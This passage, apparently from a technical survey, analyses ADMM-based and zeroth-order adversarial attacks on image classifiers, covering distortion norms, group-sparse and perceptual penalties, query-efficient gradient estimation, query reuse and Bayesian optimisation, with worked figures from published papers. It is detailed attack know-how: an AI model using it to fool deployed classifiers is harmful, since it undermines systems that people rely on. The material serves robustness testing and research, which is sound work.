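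Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2018) avoid the issue in an earlier white-box attack, described in *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, by putting the pixel limits on the copy that carries the classifier's loss. They prove that keep-or-drop is exact because the distortion copy has no limits. But the distortion copy can leave the valid pixel range until the two copies agree.

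Clipping can also fail when D is convex but doesn't split into a separate term for each entry. One example is the ℓ∞ size, which depends on the largest change anywhere. The 2018 attack minimised it numerically, with 1,000 optimiser steps per update. It is quicker to cut the largest entries down to a common level, chosen so that the total amount removed is γ/ρ. With γ/ρ = 0.1, the entries 0.6, 0.5 and 0.08 become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.08. But if the first entry is limited to 0.3, clipping afterwards gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.08, with an objective of 0.95. Lowering the second entry to 0.4 reduces the objective to 0.90.

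### What each size produces on MNIST

The black-box attack can minimise ℓ0, ℓ1 or squared ℓ2 by changing only the distortion step. The table compares the MNIST results with those of the 2018 white-box attack, which used a network with the same kinds of layers and the same 99.5% accuracy. The third column is the average ℓ1 size divided by the average number of changes.

| Size minimised | Numbers changed, black-box | Typical change | Minimised size, black-box | Minimised size, white-box |
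|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 18.5 | 0.68 | 18.5 | 15.7 |
| ℓ1 | 465 | 0.02 | 10.5 | 10.6 |
| ℓ2 | 483 | 0.05 | 1.93 | 1.87 |

The two attacks used different samples of images, so small differences between their results mean little. Still, estimating the loss gradient from queries seems to have barely increased the final distortion on this easy dataset, except for a few extra changes under ℓ0.

The ℓ0 result fits the keep-or-drop rule, which keeps only changes larger than 0.447. The typical surviving change was 0.68, about two-thirds of the range from black to white. Such a perturbation looks like a few bright or dark specks.

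The ℓ1 result is more surprising, because soft thresholding should produce many exact zeros, yet the attack changed 465 of the 784 pixels, almost as many as the ℓ2 version. The pixel limits alone could explain this count. About four-fifths of a typical MNIST image is black, and a black pixel can't get darker. If half of the attempted changes to black pixels were negative, clipping would cancel about 314 of them and leave 470 pixels changed. The ℓ1 rule apparently added few zeros beyond these, perhaps because these runs used a smaller γ/ρ. A tester who wants to know how few pixels can fool a model should minimise ℓ0, and count the changed pixels whichever norm is used.

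The ℓ0 version is sensitive to ρ. In the 2018 attack, Zhao and colleagues found that a larger ρ raised the success rate but changed more pixel values, because it lowers the threshold a change must exceed to be kept. They searched over nine values of ρ for each attack, starting at 3 on MNIST, which gives a threshold of 0.82. With ten ADMM rounds per value and 1,000 optimiser steps per round, the search uses 90,000 gradients. At 21 queries per estimated gradient, it would take a black-box attacker about 1.9 million queries.

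### Perturbing whole regions

An ℓ0 attack counts changed numbers but ignores where they are. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, wanted perturbations concentrated in a few regions, partly to see which parts of an image a classifier relies on. They slid a square window over the image and treated the numbers inside it at each position as a group. Then they added a second penalty to the white-box objective:

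f(x0 + δ, t) + γ‖δ‖₂² + τ Σ_G ‖δ_G‖₂,

where δ_G is the part of the perturbation inside group G and τ is the weight on the group penalty. The ℓ2 size of each group is not squared. If it were, the penalty would separate into single numbers and shrink them all without setting any to 0.

For groups that don't overlap, the update again has a formula. If c_G is the point that the group's new values should stay near, the attacker multiplies the whole group by

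max(0, 1 − τ/(ρ‖c_G‖₂)).

With τ/ρ = 0.1, a group containing 0.3 and 0.4 has an ℓ2 size of 0.5, so it shrinks by a fifth to 0.24 and 0.32. A group containing 0.06 and 0.05 has a size of only 0.078, so both values become 0. A group containing 0.6 and 0.05 becomes 0.50 and 0.042, whereas the ℓ1 rule would set the smaller value to 0. A small change survives if its group also contains a large one, so the penalty concentrates the perturbation in regions.

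Clipping after this formula is not always exact, because the group penalty links the numbers in a group. If the first pixel in the group with 0.3 and 0.4 is already white and can't rise, clipping gives 0 and 0.32, but the best permitted answer is 0 and 0.3. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by using separate copies of the perturbation for the squared ℓ2 term, the group penalty and the limits. Each copy has an exact formula, and ADMM brings all three into agreement with the copy used for the loss.

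Overlapping groups need more copies of the perturbation. If a pixel belongs to two groups, shrinking one group changes the size of the other, so the attacker can't update them independently. Xu and colleagues give every group its own full copy, shrink only that group's numbers in it, and use ADMM to reconcile the copies.

Storing a full copy for each group uses a lot of memory. A 3 × 3 window that moves one pixel at a time has 676 positions on an MNIST image. Each copy has 784 numbers, so the copies take 529,984 numbers in total, and there are as many multipliers. On CIFAR-10, there are 900 positions and the copies take about 2.8 million numbers. Copying only the numbers inside each group would save most of this memory, taking 6,084 numbers on MNIST.

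Xu and colleagues compared their attack with Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which minimises ℓ2 distortion. The results are averages for randomly chosen target classes, and every attack succeeded.

| Dataset and attack | Numbers changed | ℓ2 size | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 493 | 1.90 | 0.53 |
| MNIST, separate groups | 119 | 2.16 | 0.47 |
| MNIST, overlapping groups | 157 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
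| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner | 263,140 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet, separate groups | 52,328 | 1.06 | 0.075 |

The group penalty cut the number of changes by about four-fifths on ImageNet, but the largest change more than doubled. An attack that minimises ℓ2 isn't designed to leave input values unchanged, so it is a weak baseline for the number of changes. However, its many small changes do seem necessary. When Xu and colleagues kept only its largest changes, to match the sparsity of the group attack, just 6.7% of its examples still worked. The 2018 ℓ0 attack changed far fewer values on MNIST than the group attack did, so the group penalty is useful for finding regions rather than minimising the number of changes.

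### Group penalties without gradients

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) brought overlapping groups to the black-box setting in *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization*. They looked for one perturbation that would work on 20 MNIST images of the same class, or on 30 CIFAR-10 images, without changing any pixel value by more than 0.4. The groups were 3 × 3 windows, each shifted one pixel from the last. They handled the known penalties with closed-form updates and estimated only the gradient of the loss.

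The shared perturbation has to keep every image within the valid pixel range. If a pixel is black in even one of the 20 MNIST images, the perturbation can't darken it in any of them. Since MNIST images are mostly black background, the attack could probably do little except brighten pixels.

Huang and colleagues estimated the gradient one coordinate at a time, using two loss values for each. A full gradient takes 31,360 loss values for the 20 MNIST images and 184,320 for the 30 CIFAR-10 images. Even a step that uses new estimates from four MNIST images takes 6,272. The attack loss fell in fewer iterations than with the methods they compared, and their example pictures show successful, clustered perturbations. But they report no success rates or query totals, so the experiment doesn't establish how many queries a group-sparse attack needs. For a single image, a tester could combine the same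 group update with 20 random directions and use 21 queries per step, though the noisier gradient might lead to worse choices of region.

More recent white-box work avoids the extra copies. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replace the group penalty with a smooth count of the changed groups:

Σ_G (1 − exp(−‖δ_G‖₂²/2σ²)).

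A group adds almost 0 to the sum if its ℓ2 size is well below σ, and almost 1 if it is well above σ. With σ = 0.1, a group of size 0.02 adds 0.02 and a group of size 0.3 adds 0.99. The attack starts with a large σ and reduces it in stages, usually by half. At σ = 0.01, the group of size 0.02 adds 0.86, so the sum is closer to a true count.

This function has a gradient everywhere, even when groups overlap, so the attacker can use ordinary gradient steps with a single copy of the perturbation. The steps bring small changes close to 0 but rarely to exactly 0. Rounding the finished image to the 256 standard pixel levels removes the small changes that remain.

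Heshmati and colleagues tested the method on ViT-s16, an ImageNet classifier. In untargeted attacks that also restrained the largest change, it altered 1,249 pixels on average, against 6,111 for the attack of Xu and colleagues. Its largest change was also smaller, at 0.029 against 0.042, and both attacks always succeeded. Without that restraint, the method was less sparse than a competing group attack called GSE, changing 860 pixels against GSE's 374, and GSE also always succeeded.

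The ImageNet runs used ten stages of 200 steps. At 21 queries per step, a black-box attacker would need 42,000 queries if the gradient estimates were accurate enough. If the attack failed, the attacker would have to start again with a heavier weight on the loss.

### Distances that model human vision

Perceptual distances approximate how different two images look to a person. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure in two images and equals 1 when they are identical, so an attacker can use 1 − SSIM as D. LPIPS runs both images through a neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal features are for the two images.

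The attacker has the program for either distance and can usually differentiate it without queries. But there is no simple formula for the distortion step. SSIM combines averages and variances from overlapping patches in a ratio, and LPIPS passes every pixel through many layers of a network, so the problem doesn't separate into single numbers. Setting the gradient of the step's objective to 0 gives only

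z = a − (γ/ρ)∇D(z),

with z on both sides. The attacker has to solve this by repeated gradient steps, which take computing time but no queries. They may end at a local minimum, since neither distance is convex in general.

Li and Chen (2020), in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, add λ times the perceptual distance to the queried loss and run the search on the whole sum. They do not use the gradient of the distance, pointing out that it can take a lot of computation and that some rank-based measures have no gradient.

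The attacker keeps a probability for each permitted change to each pixel. In the main version, the permitted changes are −ε, 0 and ε, with the same change in all three colour channels. At each step, the attacker takes the best perturbation so far, redraws the changes for 1% of its pixels, and computes the new total. The attacker raises the probabilities of the changes just drawn if the total falls below the previous best, and lowers them otherwise. The attack stops as soon as the model returns a wrong label.

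Li and Chen tested different values of λ on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. These are the results for ResNet50 with 1 − SSIM as the distance.

| λ | Success | 1 − SSIM | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.091 | 356 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.076 | 401 |
| 100 | 97.4% | 0.036 | 1,395 |
| 200 | 92.2% | 0.025 | 2,534 |
| searched from 0 to 1,000 | 100% | 0.009 | 7,678 |

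The attack can reduce visible distortion by a factor of ten, but it then needs more than twenty times as many queries. Some of those queries may be avoidable. On a 299 × 299 image, each step redraws about 894 pixels and gets one total for all of them. That total does not show which changes were most visible, but the gradient of SSIM would show this without a query. Li and Chen did not compare their attack with one that used this gradient, so the number of queries it could save is unknown.

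Adding a perceptual distance to an existing attack reduced distortion much less. With λ = 10 on Inception-v3, the Square Attack's 1 − SSIM fell only from 0.280 to 0.260. For Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, 1 − SSIM fell from 0.343 to 0.333, while the success rate dropped from 96.5% to 80%. The Square Attack changes whole squares at a time, which leaves it few ways to make a perturbation less visible.

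Li and Chen also asked ten people to compare their adversarial images with those from other attacks, 100 pairs each. The participants found the noise from the new attack less noticeable in 82.1% of comparisons and saw no difference in another 10%. These images came from the version that searches over λ, which used more than 7,000 queries on average. Most of the competing attacks used fewer than 1,400, so part of the preference may reflect the extra queries.

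## Updating the perturbation from random queries

In ADMM, all the queries go into the δ-update, which has to minimise

f(x0 + δ, t) + (ρ/2)‖δ − b‖₂², where b = z + u/ρ.

ZO-ADMM is the version of Zhao and colleagues' attack that uses gradient estimates. In each round it makes one rough estimate and takes one step.

### Estimating a gradient with 21 queries

The attacker draws Q random directions v_1, …, v_Q, each a list of d numbers with an ℓ2 size of 1. They query the model at x0 + δ, and then at a distance ν from it along each direction. The random gradient estimate is

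ĝ = (d/(νQ)) Σ_j [f(x0 + δ + νv_j, t) − f(x0 + δ, t)] v_j.

Each direction's weight is proportional to how much the loss rises along it, and is negative if the loss falls. A random direction usually captures only a small part of the gradient, and the factor d corrects for this.

Suppose an image has only two numbers and the true gradient is (3, 0). Along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the loss rises by 1.8 per unit of distance, so this direction contributes 2 × 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88). Along (−0.8, 0.6), the loss falls by 2.4 per unit, which contributes (3.84, −2.88). Each contribution is a poor estimate of the gradient, but their average is (3, 0) because two directions at right angles span the plane. Twenty directions span only a small part of an MNIST image's 784 dimensions.

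The estimate takes Q + 1 queries, or 21 with Zhao and colleagues' Q = 20. The query-limited attack of Ilyas and colleagues measures the loss on both sides of δ. This takes 2Q queries, or 40 for the same Q, but cancels much of the error from curvature in the loss.

Zhao and colleagues set ν to 0.5 on all three datasets. Spread over a whole image, this changes a typical pixel value by 0.018 on MNIST, 0.009 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, each probe moves the image farther in ℓ2 distance than the average final perturbation, which was 0.417. The estimate therefore averages the slope over a region wider than the perturbation.

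On ImageNet, a change of 0.001 is only a quarter of the gap between neighbouring pixel levels in an ordinary image file. A service that accepts only such files would round much of the probe away. The formula can also push probes outside the valid pixel range, for example by darkening a pixel that is already black. A tester of a real service would have to clip and round the probes, then replace νv_j with the resulting changes to the image.

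### Taking one step instead of solving the problem

The attacker would take many gradient steps to solve the δ-update fully, and would need a new gradient estimate for each. A thousand steps would use 21,000 queries in a single ADMM round.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this by replacing f with a straight-line approximation around the current perturbation δ_k. They add a penalty for moving far from δ_k, where the approximation is less reliable:

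ĝᵀ(δ − δ_k) + (η/2)‖δ − δ_k‖₂².

Here η is a weight, so a larger η means a smaller step. (In the gradient and proximal steps described earlier, η was the step size itself.) With this approximation, the slope of the whole δ-update is 0 when

ĝ + η(δ − δ_k) + ρ(δ − b) = 0,

which gives the new perturbation directly:

δ_{k+1} = (ηδ_k + ρb − ĝ)/(η + ρ).

The attacker takes a weighted average of δ_k and b, then subtracts ĝ/(η + ρ), where ĝ is the estimated gradient. The weight ρ therefore limits the step size and also keeps the copies close together. With the published settings, 1/(η + ρ) is at most 0.1 on MNIST and 0.0005 on CIFAR-10. Zhao and colleagues also suggest raising η in proportion to the square root of the round number, so that later gradient estimates change the perturbation less.

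One estimate per round is enough because z and u change before the next round, which would make an exact minimum for the current b out of date. An attacker who spreads 21,000 queries over 1,000 rounds can update z and u after every estimate.

Zhao and colleagues credit this shortcut for the drop in queries compared with ZOO, but the random directions are a more likely reason, as they were for AutoZOOM. The shortcut makes ADMM practical, but it does not explain the difference from ZOO, which also takes a step after each estimate and so has no inner problem to shorten.

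### One pixel through a full iteration

Take a pixel with δ = 0.2 and u = 0, and let γ = 1, ρ = 10 and η = 5. The distortion is squared ℓ2, and the pixel has room to change.

**Update z.** Since u is 0, a = 0.2, and z = 10 × 0.2/12 ≈ 0.167.

The attacker makes 21 queries and estimates a gradient of −3 for this pixel, so raising the pixel should lower the loss. Since b = z ≈ 0.167, the new δ is (5 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.167 + 3)/15 ≈ 0.378.

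**Update u.** The new u is 10 × (0.167 − 0.378) ≈ −2.11.

In the next round, a = 0.378 + 0.211 = 0.589, so z ≈ 0.491. If the attacker had left u at 0, z would have been 0.315.

The multiplier u carries the estimated slope into the z-update, which makes no queries of its own. Rearranging the update formulas gives

u_{k+1} = ĝ + η(δ_{k+1} − δ_k).

Here that is −3 + 5 × 0.178 ≈ −2.11. Huang and colleagues derive the same relation for their ADMM attack. As δ converges, the last term vanishes and u approaches the latest gradient estimate.

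The z-update starts from a = δ − u/ρ, which is close to an ordinary gradient step of size 1/ρ. The attacker then applies the proximal formula for D. In this form, ZO-ADMM is nearly a plain proximal attack, so the two would probably perform similarly.

Suppose κ = 0 and the model returns the target label once δ reaches 0.378. The loss is then flat, so the next estimates are 0 if no probe crosses back over the boundary.

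| Round | Estimated gradient | z | New δ | New u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 0.167 | 0.378 | −2.11 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.491 | 0.312 | −0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.274 | −0.19 |

The value of z overshoots in round 2 because the attacker computes it from the old u before learning that the loss is flat. It shrinks from round 3 on.

### How large the error is

A small step ν along a direction v changes the loss by about νgᵀv, where g is the true gradient. One direction therefore gives the gradient estimate d(gᵀv)v.

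This estimate is right on average. A random direction of length 1 is equally likely to point anywhere, so the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix divided by d, and the average estimate is g. The squared length of the estimate is d²(gᵀv)². Since (gᵀv)² averages ‖g‖²/d, the squared length averages d‖g‖². Subtracting the squared length of g itself leaves an expected squared error of (d − 1)‖g‖². Averaging Q independent directions divides this by Q:

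expected squared error = (d − 1)‖g‖²/Q.

With Q = 20, the squared error is 39‖g‖² on MNIST and 154‖g‖² on CIFAR-10. The typical error is therefore 6.3 times as long as the true gradient on MNIST and 12.4 times as long on CIFAR-10.

An attack can still make progress with such estimates, because the errors point in different directions from round to round and partly cancel. But each step has to be short. If the slope of the loss changes at a rate of at most L, a step of size s lowers the loss on average by at least

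s‖g‖² − (L/2)s²(1 + (d − 1)/Q)‖g‖².

The best s is smaller than with the true gradient by a factor of 1 + (d − 1)/Q, which is about 40 on MNIST. Forty of these shorter steps guarantee about as much progress as one step along the true gradient, and they take 843 queries, compared with 785 to estimate the full gradient one pixel at a time. On CIFAR-10 the figures are 3,246 and 3,073.

By this calculation, random directions don't reduce the total number of queries needed for a given amount of guaranteed progress, but they let the attacker start updating the perturbation after 21 queries. On MNIST, ZO-ADMM first succeeded after 494 queries on average, fewer than a single full gradient estimate would have needed.

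### Does separating the distortion reduce the noise?

Estimating only the unknown part of the gradient can give a larger error than estimating the whole gradient. The error depends on the length of the gradient being estimated, and adding the distortion can make that gradient shorter.

If D is the squared ℓ2 size, its weighted gradient is 2γδ, and a joint estimate of f + γD has an expected squared error of (d − 1)‖g + 2γδ‖²/Q. While an attack is working towards success, the loss usually pushes δ outwards and the distortion pulls it back, so g and 2γδ partly cancel. In the example above, the loss slope is −3 and the distortion slope is 0.4, which add up to −2.6. If every pixel had the same ratio, the joint estimate would have 25% less squared error than the separate one. At a smooth minimum the two gradients cancel completely, so the joint estimate has no error for small ν, while the separate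 estimate still has an expected squared error of (d − 1)‖g‖²/Q.

Estimating the loss gradient separately from the distortion gradient often increases noise before the attack succeeds, but reduces it afterward, while the attack is shrinking the perturbation. After a success, the loss is flat, so the separate estimate is exactly 0, whereas a joint estimate adds noise to a distortion gradient that the attacker already knows.

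A large ν makes a joint estimate less accurate. When a probe moves δ by νv, the squared ℓ2 size changes by 2νδᵀv + ν². The ν² term is the same in every direction, so it gives no information about the slope, but the formula still multiplies it by d/ν and a random direction. The typical extra error is γνd/√Q. With ν = 0.5 on MNIST, that is 88γ, while the true distortion gradient of a finished perturbation has a length of only about 4γ, so a joint estimate would be much worse with these settings. Querying at both δ + νv and δ − νv would remove this extra error.

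A tester can also get the benefit of cancellation while keeping the terms separate. With h = 2γδ, they can use

ĝ + (d/Q) Σ_j (hᵀv_j)v_j − h

as the estimate of g. The two added terms cancel on average, so the estimate is still right on average for small ν. Its expected squared error is (d − 1)‖g + h‖²/Q, the same as for the joint estimate, and it needs no extra queries. The tester should add these terms only while the loss is sloping, because they add noise when it is flat.

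Separation has a clearer advantage when D has jumps or the problem has hard limits. Suppose D is the ℓ0 size and the current perturbation changes 18 pixels of an MNIST image. Nearly every random probe changes all 784 pixels, so the count rises by 766 whichever direction the attacker tries. The attacker can't tell from these differences which pixels to restore, whereas the keep-or-drop rule solves the problem exactly. Probes also can't estimate the slope of a hard limit, but clipping in the z-update enforces the limit exactly.

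### What the convergence proofs assume

Proofs that such methods converge usually assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at a rate of at most L. They also restrict the step size, because a long step can overshoot when the gradient changes quickly. If each step uses only some of the images, the proofs often assume that gradients vary by a limited amount from image to image. This bounded-variance assumption holds automatically when the attack uses one image and the model always returns the same output for the same input, but it may not hold when a defence adds noise.

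For ZO-ADMM, Zhao and colleagues cite a proof about linearised ADMM on nonconvex problems. They also cite an analysis of ADMM with estimated gradients, but Huang and colleagues say that analysis covers only convex losses.

Huang and colleagues extended ADMM with estimated gradients to nonconvex losses. They assume that the loss is smooth, that its gradient is bounded, that the loss and the penalties are bounded below, and that the constraint linking the copies has full rank, as z = δ does. The penalties must also be convex, which rules out ℓ0. The proof assumes the gradient is estimated pixel by pixel, so it does not cover ZO-ADMM's random directions.

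They prove that the method gets close to a stationary point, where the copies agree and the slopes of the loss and the penalties balance. After T iterations, the expected squared distance from these conditions is at most of the order

d^(2l)/T + d^(2+2l)ν²,

where l is 0, ½ or 1, depending on how d compares with the number of images. For a few MNIST images, l is 1 and the first part is d²/T. The remark after the theorem gives d/T instead, which is 784 times smaller, so one of the two must be wrong or need further explanation.

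The theorem's settings are also far from those used in practice. For l = 1 on MNIST, the theorem requires ρ to be at least about 40,000 times L, so the ρ = 10 in ZO-ADMM would satisfy it only if L were below 0.00025. The second part of the bound does not shrink with T, so ν has to be tiny. Huang and colleagues started ν at 1/d, which is 0.0013 on MNIST, and then reduced it. Changing one pixel by that amount has no effect if a service rounds images to 256 levels.

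As with the proximal methods, the kinks in the attack loss break the smoothness assumption. Because the loss is a maximum, it also has a kink where it reaches its floor. If the slope is −3 just before the target class gets the highest score and 0 just after, no finite L bounds the change in slope. An attack with κ = 0 cannot avoid this kink, because the smallest successful perturbation lies there. Huang and colleagues used a loss of this kind in their attack experiment.

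On average, the gradient estimate from random queries matches the gradient of a smoothed loss, whose value at each perturbation is the average of the original loss over nearby perturbations. With ν = 0.5 on MNIST, the slope of the smoothed loss changes from −3 to 0 over a few hundredths of a unit instead of all at once. A proof that doesn't apply to the original loss can therefore apply to the smoothed one, but the smoothed loss may have its minimum at a slightly different perturbation.

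### Using a rough estimate to choose pixels

An attacker can combine random directions with exact measurements of selected pixels. In *Zeroth-Order Hybrid Gradient Descent*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2020) start each iteration by estimating the gradient from random directions. They then measure the slope along a subset of coordinates, favouring those where the first estimate is large. To avoid bias, they divide each measured slope by the probability of choosing that coordinate. The final estimate is a weighted average of the random and coordinate estimates.

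The hybrid works best if a few pixels matter much more than the rest. On CIFAR-10 with 50 random directions, the typical error in each entry of the rough estimate is nearly 8 times a typical true slope, so only a pixel with an unusually steep slope will stand out from the noise. If the rough estimate gave no guidance, 50 coordinates chosen evenly would give a squared error of about 60‖g‖², almost the same as the 61‖g‖² from 50 random directions. An equal mixture of the two estimates would have a squared error of about 30‖g‖², which the attacker could also get from 100 random directions.

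Sharma and colleagues tested the hybrid on CIFAR-10, with one perturbation for each of 50 random sets of ten images. The hybrid used 50 random directions and 50 coordinates per iteration, and reached a higher success rate than either random directions or coordinates alone. The rough estimates probably helped to find influential pixels, since sampling without guidance would only have matched random directions.

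The gain was modest in the one trial for which Sharma and colleagues give details. Over five images, the counts to first success total 984 for the hybrid and 1,128 for random directions, a reduction of 13%. The hybrid's final perturbation was also larger, with an ℓ2 size of 0.77 against 0.67. Sharma and colleagues label the counts as queries, but the counts are probably iterations, because some are below 40 and each iteration uses at least 100 queries.

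### Averaging past estimates and adapting the steps

Successive perturbations are usually close together, so an old gradient estimate still says something about the current slope. Adaptive methods use this by keeping a running average,

m ← βm + (1 − β)ĝ.

If the true gradient stays the same, averaging multiplies the squared error by (1 − β)/(1 + β). With the common choice β = 0.9, the factor is 1/19, as if the attacker had used 380 directions instead of 20.

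These methods also adjust the step for each pixel, moving it by an amount proportional to m/√s, where s is a running average of squared gradient values. An earlier method, ZO-AdaMM, computes s from the raw estimates. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Adaptive Zeroth-Order Optimization at Ease*, point out that most of s is then noise, which makes the steps too short. Their method, R-AdaZO, computes s from m² instead, a one-line code change.

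In an attack on one MNIST image, repeated five times, R-AdaZO needed about 2,900 iterations to succeed. ZO-AdaMM needed 15,500, and a method with adjusted steps but no running average of the gradient needed 15,600. Averaging alone made almost no difference, so the improvement comes from the new s. Part of that may come from longer steps. With β = 0.9, the noise in √s falls by a factor of up to 4.4, which lengthens the steps by the same factor if the base step size stays the same. A larger base step might give ZO-AdaMM some of this benefit.

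### Reusing old queries

In *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization*, Qiu, Xie and colleagues (2025) propose ZoAR, which keeps the individual loss values from recent iterations and makes two changes to the random gradient estimate.

First, the method subtracts the average of the recent probe values instead of the loss at δ. This avoids querying the loss at δ and removes any increase shared by all the probes, such as the ν² term that spoiled the joint estimate. The paper also proves that, for random directions of length 1, the expected value approximated by this average is the baseline that minimises the variance of the estimate.

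ZoAR also uses all the probes from the last N iterations to compute each estimate. With N = 6 and 20 new queries per iteration, each estimate uses 120 directions. On MNIST, the expected squared error would fall from 39‖g‖² to about 6.5‖g‖² if δ did not change between iterations.

But δ moves, so the estimate approximates the average gradient over the last N positions. Suppose the slope was −3 for several rounds and is now 0 because the attack has just succeeded. With N = 6, the estimate still averages −2.5, so the attack keeps enlarging the perturbation for several rounds. The loss was also higher when the older probes were made, which adds noise to their differences from the shared average. The attacker could reduce this noise by subtracting a separate average for each iteration.

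Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, use the stored probes to estimate curvature as well, which is how quickly the slope changes in each direction. Their method, ZoVH, takes shorter steps where the curvature is high and longer ones where it is low. Estimating the curvature needs no extra queries because ZoVH uses the same probes as for the slope. But a few dozen probes can describe the curvature in only a few dozen directions, out of 784 on MNIST.

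Both methods needed fewer iterations than the plain estimate in attacks on a small MNIST network.

| Test | Method | Iterations to success |
|---|---|---|
| ZoAR, ZO-AdaMM steps, 5 runs | Plain estimate | 6,530 |
| | Averaged baseline only | 3,260 |
| | Baseline and reuse | 1,100 |
| ZoAR, R-AdaZO steps, 5 runs | Plain estimate | 2,330 |
| | Averaged baseline only | 1,240 |
| | Baseline and reuse | 856 |
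| ZoVH, 10 runs | Plain estimate | 1,629 |
| | ZoAR with reuse | 538 |
| | ZoVH without reuse | 536 |
| | ZoVH with reuse | 403 |

The averaged baseline alone roughly halved the number of iterations, and reuse lowered it further. Reuse helped less with R-AdaZO's steps, which already average out some of the noise. ZoVH without reuse did no better than ZoAR with it, so most of the gain over the plain estimate did not require estimating curvature. ZoVH with reuse took 25% fewer iterations than ZoAR.

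These tests are too small to predict how many queries an attack would save in practice. They count iterations up to the first success, and their results tables omit distortion. An attack that succeeds sooner may do so with a larger perturbation. Repeating an attack on one image, as Shu and colleagues did, shows how much the random directions affect the result, but not how much results vary between images.

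Iteration counts also depend heavily on the details of the experiment. ZO-AdaMM took 15,500 iterations in the test by Shu and colleagues and 6,530 in the ZoAR test, although the two tests shared the same basic set-up. ZO-ADMM's 494 queries to a first success on MNIST correspond to about 23 iterations, even though its attacks were targeted. This gap probably reflects different limits, step sizes and models, so it does not show that ZO-ADMM is better.

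A tester could substitute any of these estimates for ĝ in ZO-ADMM's δ-update. The formula also allows a separate η for each pixel, which would adapt the step sizes without adding queries. None of these studies tested its method inside ADMM, so a tester should first compare the options on a few images at equal query counts and equal distortion. The averaged baseline is the easiest to try first, because it needs no old queries and does not keep pushing δ after the attack succeeds.

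## Starting with Bayesian optimisation and finishing with gradient estimates

ZO-ADMM makes 21 queries at each step and then discards the results. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the results so far and uses it to choose the next query. BO-ADMM, the version of Zhao and colleagues' attack that uses Bayesian optimisation, changes only the δ-update and keeps the same z-update and u-update. *ADMMBO* (Ariafar, Coll-Font and colleagues, 2019) had already combined Bayesian optimisation with ADMM for problems with unknown constraints.

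### Predicting the loss at an untried perturbation

The statistical model is a Gaussian process. For any untried perturbation, it gives a predicted value μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar perturbations give similar values, and a formula called a kernel defines "similar". BO-ADMM uses the Matérn 5/2 kernel:

k(δ, δ′) = θ₀²(1 + √5 r + 5r²/3)e^(−√5 r), where r² = Σ (δ_i − δ′_i)²/θ_i².

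Each θ_i is a length scale that sets how far coordinate i can move before an earlier query result stops being informative. The variance before any query is θ₀².

Suppose the attacker has made n queries and y lists the values. Let K hold the kernel values between every pair of queried perturbations, let c hold those between the new perturbation and each queried one, and let s² be the noise variance. Then

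μ = cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ² = θ₀² − cᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹c.

Suppose θ₀ = 1, there is no noise, and a single query returned 2. One length scale from the queried point, the kernel is 0.524, so μ is 1.05 and σ is 0.85. Two length scales away, μ is 0.28 and σ is 0.99. Farther out, the prediction approaches 0, the mean that Zhao and colleagues assume before any query.

### Choosing the next query

The attacker wants a value below l⁺, the lowest found so far. Expected improvement is the average amount by which a new query would beat l⁺, counting a worse result as 0:

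EI = (l⁺ − μ)Φ(Z) + σφ(Z), where Z = (l⁺ − μ)/σ.

Here φ is the standard normal bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of Z. The table compares three candidates when l⁺ = 1.

| Candidate | μ | σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably slightly better | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.108 |
| Probably worse, but uncertain | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.153 |
| Very close to the best old query | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.008 |

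The attacker should query the uncertain candidate, because it has a fair chance of being much better. Computing expected improvement takes no queries, so the attacker can maximise it by gradient ascent and clip the result to the permitted range before querying the model. According to *BO-DBA* (2021), a label-only attack, most Bayesian attacks use expected improvement because it converges better.

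### Modelling a penalty that the attacker already knows

The δ-update minimises

l(δ) = f(x0 + δ, t) + (ρ/2)‖δ − b‖₂².

Zhao and colleagues fit the Gaussian process to l as a whole, so the standard formulas apply directly to the function they want to minimise. But the process must then estimate the squared penalty from queries, even though the attacker knows it exactly.

The penalty can also be much larger than the loss. With ZO-ADMM's values of ρ, a perturbation at an ℓ2 distance of 1 from b has a penalty of 5 on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. In the earlier example of a very confident model, the log loss was 9.21.

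The assumed mean of 0 causes more trouble. When κ = 0, neither part of l can be negative, so 0 is the best possible value. Unless the code rescales the values first, the process predicts values near 0 wherever it has no data, even far from b, where the penalty guarantees that l is large.

An attacker who models only f can add the penalty afterwards:

μ_l = μ_f + (ρ/2)‖δ − b‖₂² and σ_l = σ_f.

The expected-improvement formula still works with these values. Suppose l⁺ = 6 on MNIST, and an untried perturbation is 2 away from b, which gives a penalty of 20. If the process has no data nearby and σ is 3, the expected improvement is about 6 when modelling l but about one millionth when modelling f alone, so an attacker who models f alone doesn't waste a query there.

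Modelling f also makes old queries easier to reuse. The point b moves in every ADMM round, which changes l everywhere but does not affect f.

*Bayesian Optimization of Composite Functions* (2019) develops the general method of modelling an unknown inner function and applying a known outer formula exactly. *Thinking inside the box* (2022) is a tutorial on such methods. A score-based attacker could also model each class's log probability separately, since one query returns them all. But the largest of several uncertain values does not follow a normal distribution, so the attacker would have to estimate the expected improvement by sampling.

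### Fifty points in thousands of dimensions

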